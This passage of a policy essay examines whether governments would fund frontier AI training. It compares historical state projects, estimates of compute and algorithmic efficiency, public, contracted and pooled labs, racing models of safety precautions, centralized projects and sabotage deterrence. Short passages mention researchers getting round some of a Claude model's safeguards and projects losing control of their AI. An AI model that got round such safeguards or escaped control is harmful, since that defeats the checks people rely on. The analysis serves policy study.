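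In practice the treaty kept Britain in the project. The Labour government that took office in October 1964, during an economic crisis, tried to cancel Concorde. Its law officers warned that France would win a case at the International Court of Justice and that damages could reach about £200 million. The National Archives' *Briefing notes for the Prime Minister* (1964), written in secret for the previous prime minister that June, had put the total cost at £275 million or more. Britain's half would have been a little under £140 million, so building the aircraft looked cheaper than cancelling it. In terms of the R + S rule, the avoidable cost of continuing was negative.

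France's threat to go to court may have been empty. Roy Jenkins, the aviation minister at the time, later heard from senior but unverifiable sources that France had been about to give up. But Handel Davies, an official who knew his French counterparts well, thought they would have carried out the threat.

For the next ten years ministers reconsidered Concorde every three to six months. The United States abandoned its own supersonic airliner in 1971, which removed the main rival. In January 1973 Pan American dropped its Concorde reservations, and the remaining foreign market collapsed. In early 1974 a joint committee of British and French officials concluded that the aircraft was not commercially viable. That July, Prime Minister Wilson and President Giscard d'Estaing agreed in about 15 minutes to finish 16 aircraft but build no more.

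By that April, £405 million of an estimated £535 million in development costs, apparently Britain's share, had already been spent, according to a speaker in the House of Lords (Hansard, 1974). Finishing development would therefore cost only about £130 million more, while cancelling would put people out of work, many of them in Bristol, where Benn was a member of Parliament.

By the end of 1980, Concorde had cost British taxpayers £849 million at the prices of the time, or £2,007 million at 1979 prices (Hansard (1981)), which is roughly £10 billion today. The 1962 estimate for Britain was £75 million to £85 million (Hansard (1985)). France spent £552 million on development and Britain spent £574 million (Hansard (1982)). British Airways and Air France received 14 of the 16 aircraft more or less free. The British government paid support costs until 1984 and the French government until 1987,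 about 25 years after the treaty.

The project lasted so long partly because it was affordable. The British cost averaged about £110 million a year at 1979 prices, under 0.1% of GDP, and a Treasury can oppose a project of that size for decades without being forced to end it.

### Japan's Fifth Generation

In 1982 Japan's trade ministry, MITI, began a project to build computers that could reason from stored knowledge. Programmers would supply facts and logical rules, and many processors working in parallel would draw conclusions from them. The largest experimental machine had 512 processors, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*.

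Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Project was the only state AI race among these cases, and it was very small. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives its cost as ¥54.15 billion, or $417 million. That is roughly ¥70 billion in today's money. The project spent about ¥5 billion a year, little more than a thousandth of 1% of Japan's GDP, and employed around 100 young engineers.

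People still disagree about the purpose of Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems (FGCS) project. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that it was basic research meant to benefit the whole world, not to make Japanese industry more competitive. Foreign governments saw it as an attempt to overtake the American computer industry. Warren, in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, writes that this perceived threat prompted Britain's Alvey research programme and the American industry consortium MCC. The Pentagon also started a large programme, which included self-navigating tanks. Garvey (2020), in *“AI for Social Good” and the First AI Arms Race*, finds that the resulting race lasted more than a decade. A modest programme can evidently lead rivals to spend heavily, whatever its founders intended.

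*R&D History of the FGCS Project* explains that MITI planned the project in three stages and meant to base each stage's budget on the results of the one before. That should have made the project easier to abandon than Concorde, but Warren thought its fixed duration, milestones and promised machines had kept the researchers from adapting. By June 1992 the computer industry had moved in a different direction, and the project had missed many of its goals and produced little that Japanese companies wanted. The government offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners, according to a New York Times report reproduced by Watkins in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. It then paid for two more years of follow-up work.

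The engineers learned a lot, and Warren credits the project with scientific progress. But Japan spent a decade on one approach to AI while the industry moved away from it. A government that funded ever larger training runs could make the same mistake if researchers found a better method than scaling.

### The Super Collider

The Superconducting Super Collider was to be the world's most powerful particle accelerator, in an 87-kilometre ring under Texas. The Reagan administration wanted it to restore American leadership in high-energy physics, where Europe was taking the lead. Riordan (2016) argues that this aim determined the machine's size. A collider with half the energy would have been much cheaper, but too close to what CERN, the European physics laboratory, could build in a tunnel it already had.

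In 1989 the House of Representatives voted 331 to 92 to start building the Superconducting Super Collider. Four years later Congress killed the project, after spending about $2 billion, or roughly $4.5 billion today. Its expected cost had risen from about $4 billion to almost $11 billion, according to AIP's *Looking Back* (1993). Officials had also left about $1.1 billion for detectors, land, early operations and management out of the estimates, according to Scientific American's *The Supercollider That Never Was*. Even so, the country could easily have afforded the collider, since a billion dollars a year would have been only about 0.015% of American GDP.

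Riordan's *The Demise of the Superconducting Super Collider* (2000) stresses the end of the Cold War, after which Congress felt more pressure to cut the deficit. The project had no foreign partner whom Congress would offend by withdrawing. President Clinton's staff advised him not to ask Japan for a billion dollars because they cared more about Japanese aid to Russia.

By 1974, British ministers had already spent about three quarters of Concorde's development money, whereas Congress in 1993 had spent less than a fifth of its own project's total cost and could still save about $9 billion.

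In the same year, Congress kept the space station, which had similar problems but supported far more jobs in more places. CERN's smaller collider also survived large cost overruns. It had firm financial backing from more than 20 countries, and CERN's governing council protected it from annual votes in any one parliament.

### What kept the money coming

| | Visible rival | Clear finish line | Military use | Contracts and jobs | Hard to leave |
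|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Germany, then the Soviet Union | A working bomb, then none | Yes | Large permanent sites | Yes, while rivals are armed |
| Apollo | Soviet Union | Yes | Indirect | Spread across the country | No |
| Concorde | American airliner, until 1971 | Yes | No | Concentrated, but politically important | Yes, by treaty |
| Fifth Generation | American computer industry | Vague | No | Few | Partly, because of the fixed plan |
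| Super Collider | European physicists | Yes | No | Mostly in Texas | No |

Rivalry mattered most at the start of these programmes. It doesn't explain why some of them lasted, because every one had a rival, including the collider that failed. Concorde, for example, continued for years after its American competitor had ended.

Commitments explain continued funding better than military use does. In early 1965, while Britain was deciding to keep Concorde, it cancelled three military aircraft, the P1154, HS681 and TSR2. All three had an obvious use against the Soviet Union, but none had a treaty like Concorde's. Two years later, History Today recounts, France withdrew from a combat aircraft it was developing with Britain, although the two countries were still building Concorde together. Military use does not guarantee funding, and neither does having a partner if the agreement is easy to leave.

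Military use probably did more to keep the nuclear programme going. A weapon can seem necessary for as long as a rival also has it, whereas a seventh Moon landing was not needed for defence.

Jobs help protect a project's funding if they are spread across enough legislators' districts. The space station had that advantage over the Superconducting Super Collider. But contracts across the country did not save Apollo once it had reached the Moon, and jobs in Bristol might not have saved Concorde without the Anglo-French treaty.

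With only five cases and five conditions, several other explanations could fit the same table. The cases are also among the best-known technology projects of the twentieth century, and people tend to remember projects that were large, successful or spectacularly wasteful. Gross and Sampat (2022) make a similar point about wartime research, noting that policymakers often cite the Manhattan Project, though it was one of dozens of programmes that began under a less famous agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development.

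The famous cases show that a state can keep paying without a commercial return, but they probably exaggerate how often this happens. A fair sample would include more projects that governments dropped early, such as the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which the United States created after the oil crises of the 1970s to fund plants that industry considered too risky. President Carter had called the energy crisis the "moral equivalent of war", but oil prices fell, the Reagan administration had little interest, and the programme ended in 1986. There must be many other such projects that historians have barely written about.

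### AI already has customers

None of these programmes had revenue close to that of today's AI labs. Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 is about half the cost of the Manhattan Project in today's money. Even if the labs failed badly as businesses, some customers would keep paying, so a government would have to cover only the funding gap, whereas governments had to pay the full cost of the bomb and the Moon landing.

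But opponents can also use weak revenue as an argument against funding. The government was Apollo's only customer, so Apollo could not fail commercially, and Kennedy never had to explain why investors had pulled out. A politician who wanted to rescue AI scaling would be in the same position as Concorde's defenders in 1974, just after British Airways published its low estimate of demand.

People define AGI differently, so a race to build it would have no clear finish line. A government might declare victory early and stop, as the United States did after Apollo, or it might keep deciding that it needs a better system than its rival's, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear warheads. Continued competition seems more likely if AI turns out to be militarily decisive.

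AI scaling also differs from these earlier races in how its costs grow. Apollo's spending peaked after about six years and then fell, and Concorde's stayed small relative to the British economy. At its recent pace, the cost of frontier training systems would multiply by almost 170 in six years. The nuclear build-up shows that a state can fund a technology for generations, but in none of these cases did a state keep multiplying its spending at such a rate for long. Continued scaling would require that, at least until costs grew more slowly.

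How easily a government could leave an AI programme would depend on the contract. If it paid for one training run and then decided about the next, it could easily avoid being locked in as Britain was with Concorde. A joint project like the one Belfield proposes, with allied governments sharing the cost, could be much harder to leave if the partners signed a treaty that didn't allow withdrawal. In 1973 a British parliamentary committee criticised the decision to take Concorde to completion in a single stage, with no points at which Britain could withdraw. Belfield's pilot project would provide one such point, but the partners would still have to agree in advance on what counted as failure.

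## Whether a state programme could match private labs

A government that is willing to pay for larger training runs and can get the chips still has to use them to build a better model than private labs or a rival state can. This is hard because the best methods for using compute improve quickly and most of the people who know them work for a few companies.

A government could organise the work in three main ways:

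- A government lab. Public employees, or a university acting for the state, train the model on public machines.
- A contract with private labs. A company trains the model for a fee, keeps its staff and methods, and probably keeps its other customers.
- Forced pooling. The government makes companies put their staff, methods and compute into one project.

The Army directed the Manhattan Project but relied heavily on contractors. DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman operated uranium plants at Oak Ridge, and the University of California managed Los Alamos. Contractors still manage most of the Energy Department's laboratories. People who want a "state-run" AI programme on this model may therefore have very different organisations in mind.

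### Ten times the compute, with old methods

Effective compute is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. A new method that reaches the same ability with half the operations raises effective compute as much as doubling the number of chips would.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast methods improve. They put 179 models on a single capability scale, using results from 38 benchmarks, and assumed that

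capability = k × ln(training operations) + b

where k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of the methods, including the data. To find k, they compared models within three families of Meta's LLaMA, since each family used one training recipe at several sizes. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

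If methods become six times as efficient each year, a state programme using 18-month-old methods would trail the leading lab even with ten times its compute. The lab's methods would be 6^1.5 ≈ 14.7 times as efficient, so the programme would have 10 ÷ 14.7, or about 68%, of the lab's effective compute.

This result depends heavily on the rate of progress, which is very uncertain:

| Efficiency gain per year | Programme's effective compute, leader = 100% | Lag that cancels a tenfold compute advantage |
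|---|---|---|
| 3× | 192% | 25 months |
| 6× | 68% | 15 months |
| 9× | 37% | 13 months |
| 20× | 11% | 9 months |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the threefold rate, an earlier estimate. At that rate, the state programme would be well ahead. Ho and colleagues estimate a ninefold rate when they follow the models with the most efficient methods instead of the most capable models, and a twentyfold rate when they rely only on the LLaMA 3.1 family, though they distrust that result. Their full range runs from no progress to fiftyfold.

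They also assume that better methods help equally at every scale. Davidson (2026) notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many innovations help more in larger runs. In his example, which uses made-up numbers, a new design makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. If that is typical, a state with a huge cluster and old methods would be further behind than 68% suggests, because it would lack the methods that help most at that scale.

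### What Anthropic's figures mean for a state buyer

Labs rarely publish how much compute they use. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, released data on the training of its models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan attributes most of the growth in capabilities to better algorithms, as 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). He thinks a lab could stay at the frontier without any training run exceeding 10²⁶ operations.

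"Most" leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more.

A run of 10²⁶ operations is cheap for a state. It would take about 29,000 H100 chips 100 days at 40% of their peak speed, which uses up roughly $90 million of the chips' value, before power and salaries. The US government may already own a big enough machine. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* gives El Capitan, the Energy Department's computer for nuclear weapons research, 22% of the performance of xAI's Colossus, or about 4.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. At 40% of that speed, it would need

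10²⁶ ÷ (4.4 × 10¹⁹ × 0.4) ≈ 5.7 million seconds ≈ 66 days

The government could probably afford to repeat the final training run behind many of this year's Claude models if it knew how, but acquiring that knowledge costs more than the run itself. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because labs need it for experiments, for generating training data and for reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks. Anthropic spends close to $40 billion a year on compute, hundreds of times the cost of such a run, although a large part of that spending goes to serving customers.

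A government could also pay for an enormous training run and get a mediocre model. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than OpenAI's o3 after the first stage of training. But o3 had gone through much more reinforcement learning, and it scored 149 on Anthropic's capability index, compared with 137 for GPT-4.5. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet predicted text equally well but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index. To get such gains, a state lab would need tasks for the model to practise and reliable ways to grade its answers. Anthropic has thousands of these training environments.

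Berg and Ho's Apollo-scale run would use 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 2,000 times as many as the runs Kaplan describes. Nobody knows what it would produce. A government that wanted better AI, rather than scale for its own sake, might do better to spend much of the run's budget on research.

### What states have built so far

Governments used to own many of the best machines for AI. In 2019 Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, was among the world's leading AI supercomputers, and public bodies owned about 60% of the computing power in Epoch AI's dataset. By 2025 their share had fallen to about 15%. Epoch AI finds that public capacity grew 1.8-fold a year while private capacity grew 2.7-fold. The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of AI supercomputers, but the shift is probably too large for the missing machines to explain. If anything, governments publish more about their machines than companies do,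 so the true public share may be smaller.

State-backed models have fallen behind in a similar way. The table's compute figures for Falcon and K2-V2 are estimates based on a standard rule, which multiplies six operations by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens (words or parts of words).

| Model | Backer | Released | Training operations | A large private run of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
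| Wu Dao 2.0 | Beijing Academy of AI | June 2021 | Unknown | GPT-3, about 3 × 10²³ |
| Falcon 180B | Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi | September 2023 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | GPT-4, about 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Apertus 70B | Swiss public universities and supercomputing centre | September 2025 | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | 100 days on 100,000 H100s, about 3.4 × 10²⁶ |
| K2-V2 | Mohamed bin Zayed University, Abu Dhabi | December 2025 | 5.1 × 10²⁴ | The same |

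Falcon used about a fifth as much compute as GPT-4. Two years later, Apertus and K2-V2 each used 2% or less of the compute a large private run could use. State-backed projects were using hardly more compute than before, while private projects' compute had grown more than tenfold.

Wu Dao 2.0, built by the state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. It used only some of them for each word, so the comparison overstated its advantage, though for a while it seemed to put the academy ahead. The academy later moved to smaller open models, and people who had worked on Wu Dao went on to lead private Chinese labs.

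Falcon was probably the best downloadable model when it came out, and its ability was between that of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. K2-V2 was further from the frontier. *K2-V2* (2025) reports that the model beats Qwen2.5-72B, which Alibaba had released 15 months earlier, and approaches Alibaba's newer Qwen3-235B. Google had released the much stronger Gemini 3 Pro a few weeks before K2-V2.

Compute does not explain all of the gap. DeepSeek, a private lab, trained its V3 model with about half as many operations as Apertus and finished it nine months earlier, yet V3 was much more capable. The comparison is a little unfair to the Swiss team, which wanted a model that served many languages, respected website owners' wishes about their data and was fully public. None of these teams was trying to build the world's most capable model regardless of expense or other goals, so their results don't show how well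 a state could do if it tried.

The Swiss showed that a public supercomputing centre can learn to train a large model. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes how they adapted Alps, a national machine that scientists also use for climate models and other simulations. The team ran the training on up to 4,096 chips for about three months, and *Apertus* (2025) puts the total at some 6 million chip-hours. Preparing the text slowed the shared storage for the machine's other users. When researchers checked which websites had opted out, the traffic looked so much like a cyberattack that internet providers raised alarms. Training speeds varied from run to run until engineers moved the data to faster storage, and they had to write new low-level code for an unusual part of the model.

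A commercial lab with its own cluster would have met many of these problems years earlier, on smaller models. The Swiss solved them, then built smaller models instead of attempting a larger run. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) describes models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, distilled from an existing Apertus model with under 1% of the compute of the original 70-billion-parameter run. Small models are useful to the public and cheap to run, which again suggests that a public lab may have good reasons not to pursue frontier models.

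### The argument over public AI

Sitaraman and Pascal argue in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, a 2024 paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, that the US government should build more of its own AI. They call for public data centres, public models and many more AI experts on the government's staff, alongside private labs regulated somewhat like utilities. They argue that a government which depends on a few companies is exposed to those companies' interests. They blame decades of contracting out for high fees, failures such as the launch of the federal health-insurance website, and a loss of expertise inside government. They think in-house staff would cost less, care about the mission, and be able to tell when a contractor was offering a bad deal.

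In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Lockwood argues that this is hopelessly unrealistic. He worked at a national supercomputing centre before moving to Microsoft, so he knows both sectors but now has a professional interest in the private one. He considers hiring the biggest obstacle, and calls the idea of affordable, mission-driven AI experts "patently absurd". He also argues that government cannot replicate what the whole industry has built. He thinks Sitaraman and Pascal overlook partnerships that already work, such as the contractor-run national labs and the open-source software that both companies and governments use to train models.

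The two sides are partly arguing about different goals. Sitaraman and Pascal want an independent public option, which could be worth having even if its models were a year behind. A modest public lab might be enough to judge contractors' claims or handle sensitive work. Lockwood's objections are much stronger against a programme that has to lead the field. Even he sees a role for government in AI for science and in trustworthiness, safety and security, which is close to what the Genesis Mission does.

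### Pay

Lockwood is right that government pay is a problem, but a state programme could afford much higher salaries. Most American civil servants can't earn more than about $200,000 a year, whereas Meta reportedly offered some AI researchers packages worth more than $100 million in 2025. Paying 200 researchers $10 million a year each would cost $2 billion, less than a tenth of the price of one frontier training system. It would be harder to persuade legislators to pay a researcher 50 times as much as a senior official. A contractor-run lab could avoid the civil-service limits, though probably not the political opposition.

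Lockwood adds that, besides pay, good people want a clear mission and colleagues who work as hard as they do. In his notes, he suggests that government should plan for constant turnover, with sabbaticals and joint appointments. That would suit a research centre but would be awkward for a project whose methods lose most of their value in a year, since departing researchers take the newest methods with them.

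### Procurement, secrecy and users

Delay matters more when methods improve quickly. If methods improve sixfold a year, a lab that falls one more month behind loses about 14% of its effective compute relative to the leader, and one that falls six more months behind loses almost 60%.

Public procurement is often much slower than private construction. The Energy Department announced the contract for El Capitan in 2019, and the machine reached full capacity in late 2024. xAI built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days. El Capitan took longer partly because it used chips that AMD had not yet designed when the government signed the contract. An emergency programme could skip many procurement rules, but legislators might still influence where data centres go and change budgets from year to year, two habits mentioned in Lockwood's notes.

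Secrecy would also slow a government lab. Private labs keep their methods secret, so a state working without their help would have to start from what they had published. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors but cannot see their data, so even a leading lab doesn't know how far ahead it is. If researchers also needed security clearances, the programme would lose many foreign experts and wait months for others. The researchers it hired could not discuss their work with outsiders, though they could still read outside research.

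A secret lab would also have few users. Commercial labs learn from customers who use a model for real work and complain or leave when it fails. Lockwood thinks these customers push industry harder than researchers push a public computing centre. If a public supercomputer is late, astronomers may wait another year for a simulation, whereas an AI company can lose a fortune in a few months. A government could let its own employees use the model, and the Pentagon alone has three million staff. They would find plenty of faults, but they might have no other model to switch to.

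### Contracts and pooling

A contract with private labs avoids most of these problems. The lab keeps its researchers, methods and users, and the state provides money. The state then has to decide what to pay for. If it pays for each computing operation, the lab has no reason to be efficient. Kaplan, writing about limits on AI development, warns that developers could manipulate pretraining loss, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, at almost no commercial cost. A payment linked to loss would have the same weakness. Paying for performance on secret tests would be better, but the government would need its own experts to write them. So even a government that left training to companies would want some of the staff that Sitaraman and Pascal call for.

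Contracting with two or more competing labs would also protect the state if one lab chose the wrong methods. But the labs would repeat some of each other's experiments, and none would have all the compute.

Forced pooling would put the compute in one place and let each lab's researchers learn the others' secrets. Concentrated chip ownership would make this easier, since Epoch AI finds that five American companies held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. But their chips come from several makers and need different software.

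If pooling gave the largest project four or five times as much compute, as Berg and Ho estimate, the gain would equal nine to eleven months of algorithmic progress at the sixfold rate. A bad merger could easily waste that much time. Teams would have to agree on whose code to use and who was in charge, and some would have lost valuable shares in their old employers. A government that requisitioned the labs' chips still couldn't make their researchers enthusiastic. In 2023, OpenAI's staff quickly threatened to leave over a change of leadership they disliked. Pooling would work much better if the labs joined willingly, perhaps out of fear of a rival or because they were short of money.

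### If the labs ran out of money first

All of this assumes that private labs are healthy, but strategic funding would matter most if they were failing. Much of Lockwood's case would then be weaker. Researchers whose shares had collapsed might accept a government salary, labs might welcome a contract, and companies might offer their methods in return for a rescue. If private research had nearly stopped, the state could also catch up with the best known methods and benefit fully from its extra compute.

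But a state programme would then have to produce most of the new methods itself. If it missed a year in which methods improved sixfold, it would need six times as many chips to compensate. The government would have good reason to take over a whole research team quickly, because it could still buy chips a year later, but by then the researchers might have joined a rival or left the field.

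## What state and ideological funding would mean for AI safety

A government that took over a failing lab's researchers would also have to decide how careful they should be. Customers, courts and investors partly decide this for a commercial lab. Customers leave if a model damages their business, people who suffer harm can sue, and investors can stop funding the lab. But investors also want revenue, which gives a lab a reason to release a model before its competitors do. And shareholders can lose only what they have invested, so once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the company, they lose no more money if it is ten times larger.

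A state can wait longer than a private lab before using a model. It could keep the model in a guarded building for a year while researchers tested it, and it could reduce the number of developers by buying them out or controlling who gets chips. But a state that funds AI to get ahead of a rival may not want to wait, and its armed forces will want to use the model. Secrecy would also stop outside researchers from finding mistakes. Citizens who distrust a state AI project may have no alternative, unlike customers who can switch between private labs.

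Founders who put their mission above profit might accept a loss to delay a dangerous model, or they might hurry because they trust nobody else to build AGI.

### Why racing makes developers less careful

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, use a simple model to work out what hurry does to safety. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions:

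1. Each of n teams has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest c − s finishes first.
4. Its AI works with probability s. Otherwise there is a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds losing. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high μ means ability matters much more than cutting corners.

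Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s and losing is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se, so the team gains ε × se/μ. But it also makes its own AI riskier in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

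s = μ/(en)

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 50%, and five teams choose 20%. Adding three teams therefore raises the chance of a disaster from 50% to 80%.

Now suppose that every team knows the others' capabilities, and the best team is ahead by Δ. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to lower its own safety to s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety. The runner-up would then get s − Δ, instead of the s(1 − e) it gets by letting the leader win. Overtaking isn't worthwhile if s is at most Δ/e, so the leader sets its safety at that level. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, its safety level is 30%. If a strategic funder helps the runner-up cut the lead to 0.1, the leader's safety level falls to 10%, which makes this race more dangerous. Funding the leader would widen the lead and make the race safer.

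Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also consider teams that know only their own capability. Capable teams are then careful and weak ones gamble.

The table applies their formulas to a shift from firms to states, with μ = 1. The values of e are illustrative and assume that a state minds losing to a hostile state much more than a firm minds losing to another firm.

| What teams know | Five firms, e = 0.4 | Two firms, e = 0.4 | Two states, e = 1 |
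|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Their own | 68% | 52% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 60% | 35% | 67% |

*Chance of a disaster*

Reducing the number of competing firms from five to two lowers the risk, however much they know about each other's progress. But if two states replace the five firms, their greater enmity cancels nearly all of that benefit. If each state knows how far the other has got, the risk is higher than it was with five firms, and states spend a lot on finding that out.

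But information can also help. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a race ends if each side sees immediately when the other stops. Armstrong's model gives a different result because its teams choose their precautions once and cannot react. Inspections that confirm a pause could therefore help even if intelligence about a rival's latest model makes people reckless.

The racing model is also too optimistic in one respect, because it assumes that a team that chooses s = 1 never has an accident. A real team could take every precaution it knew of and still lose control of its AI.

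### The case for and against a single project

In the racing model, a team with no rivals has no reason to skimp on safety. A single national project would remove domestic rivals but not foreign ones.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how the US government could run a centralized AGI project, without taking a position on whether it should. The strongest reason for one may be security. Hastings-Woodhouse cites the research organisation RAND, which found that without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing a model's weights. One project would also be easier to guard than several. But a carelessly run project could damage national security more than leaving AI to private labs would.

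*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares a national project with three alternatives. It uses "lock-in" to mean that bad values or a bad regime become permanent.

| | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light regulation of private labs, much as today | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Rivals threaten to sabotage each other's AI | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
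| International ability to halt AI, then a halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

A national project could keep dangerous models away from terrorists, but Barnett and Scher think it would make war and authoritarian rule more likely. Their risk ratings are their own judgements, and they work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence built soon to cause human extinction by default. Someone more hopeful about controlling AI would think the project less likely to lose control of its AI, but might still worry about war.

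War is a danger even if neither side has a real chance of dominance. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two states could both expect to win. They also think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American project might create the race it was meant to win, much as Japan's small Fifth Generation project led other countries to spend heavily.

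Many of Hastings-Woodhouse's proposed safeguards are meant to detect danger and stop development. Technical staff would report dangerous abilities to the project's leaders and could raise objections through a protected channel. A board of experts, with legal authority from Congress, could refuse permission to train a new model. OpenAI's board had similar authority over the company's chief executive in 2023, and most of its members lost their seats within days of using it. The expert board might also be removed quickly if its refusal meant asking a president to let China go first.

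The staff would also report test results every quarter, and whenever effective compute had grown by a set factor. OpenAI's safety framework uses a factor of two. An Apollo-scale run would use about 2,000 times as many operations as most of this year's Claude models, which is eleven doublings before counting any gains from better methods. Because investors tend to scale up in stages, researchers get regular chances to look for new dangers. A government that jumped straight to the largest run it could afford would lose most of those chances, unless it repeatedly paused the run to test the model.

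### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, doubt that rivals would let a state finish building superintelligence. If the state got close, its rivals would lose whether it controlled the system and dominated them, or failed to control it and endangered everyone. They would therefore have a reason to sabotage the project first. They could secretly degrade its training runs, attack it openly with cyberweapons or, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. This threat would deter states from trying for dominance.

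Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the AI powers. To keep that position stable, they want states to build data centres far from cities, let rivals see some of what happens inside them, and make clear in advance how they would escalate.

The threat of sabotage would make strategic funding less attractive, but might not stop it. In the earlier example, a $100 billion run returns $40 billion, and a government that values being first at $10 trillion pays the difference if the run raises its chance of being first by at least 0.6 percentage points. If a rival has a 50% chance of wrecking the run before it produces anything, the expected return falls to $20 billion and the funding gap grows to $80 billion. Because the run would help only if it survived, it would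 then have to raise the government's chance by 1.6 points. For the trillion-dollar run, the required increase goes from 9.4 points to 19.4. A government convinced that the run would produce AGI could still decide to pay.

Barnett and Scher worry most that the arrangement requires projects to be secure enough to keep out terrorists but open enough for rival states to watch and sabotage them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that well-funded projects may become very hard to sabotage covertly. That would leave only the threat of a physical attack, which they consider dangerously unstable.

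After Iran attacked data centres in the Gulf, the UAE began considering ways to protect its AI campus instead of abandoning it, which somewhat supports this objection. Those attacks were part of an ordinary war, so they are weak evidence about whether a state would bomb a rival's data centre to stop a training run.

Better training methods make deterrence harder too. If 29,000 H100 chips can train a frontier model in 100 days, a rival has to watch many more sites than if training one takes a million.

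### What Washington could do without paying

In 2026, the US government showed that it could put heavy pressure on a lab without funding its training runs.

Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) uses a court opinion to summarise what happened next. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to agree, and Anthropic refused. Hegseth then declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and in early March his department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

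Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), a judge ruled in August that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government. In September an appeals court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in the other case. The majority accepted that Claude could be unreliable in military operations because of its restrictions and the unresolved dispute. The dissenting judge thought the law did not cover a contractor that openly enforced its own restrictions. In October Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it will probably do so.

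Anthropic could afford to lose a contract worth about a day's revenue, and two months after losing the appeal it sold shares at its highest valuation yet. A lab that needed $60 billion from the Pentagon to train its next model could hardly have turned Hegseth down. Strategic funding would weaken a lab's ability to set its own limits on military use, even if the contract didn't forbid those limits.

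In June the government wanted more restrictions. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has weaker safeguards and was available only to a few trusted partners. Three days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to both, after officials learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it shut both models off for everyone.

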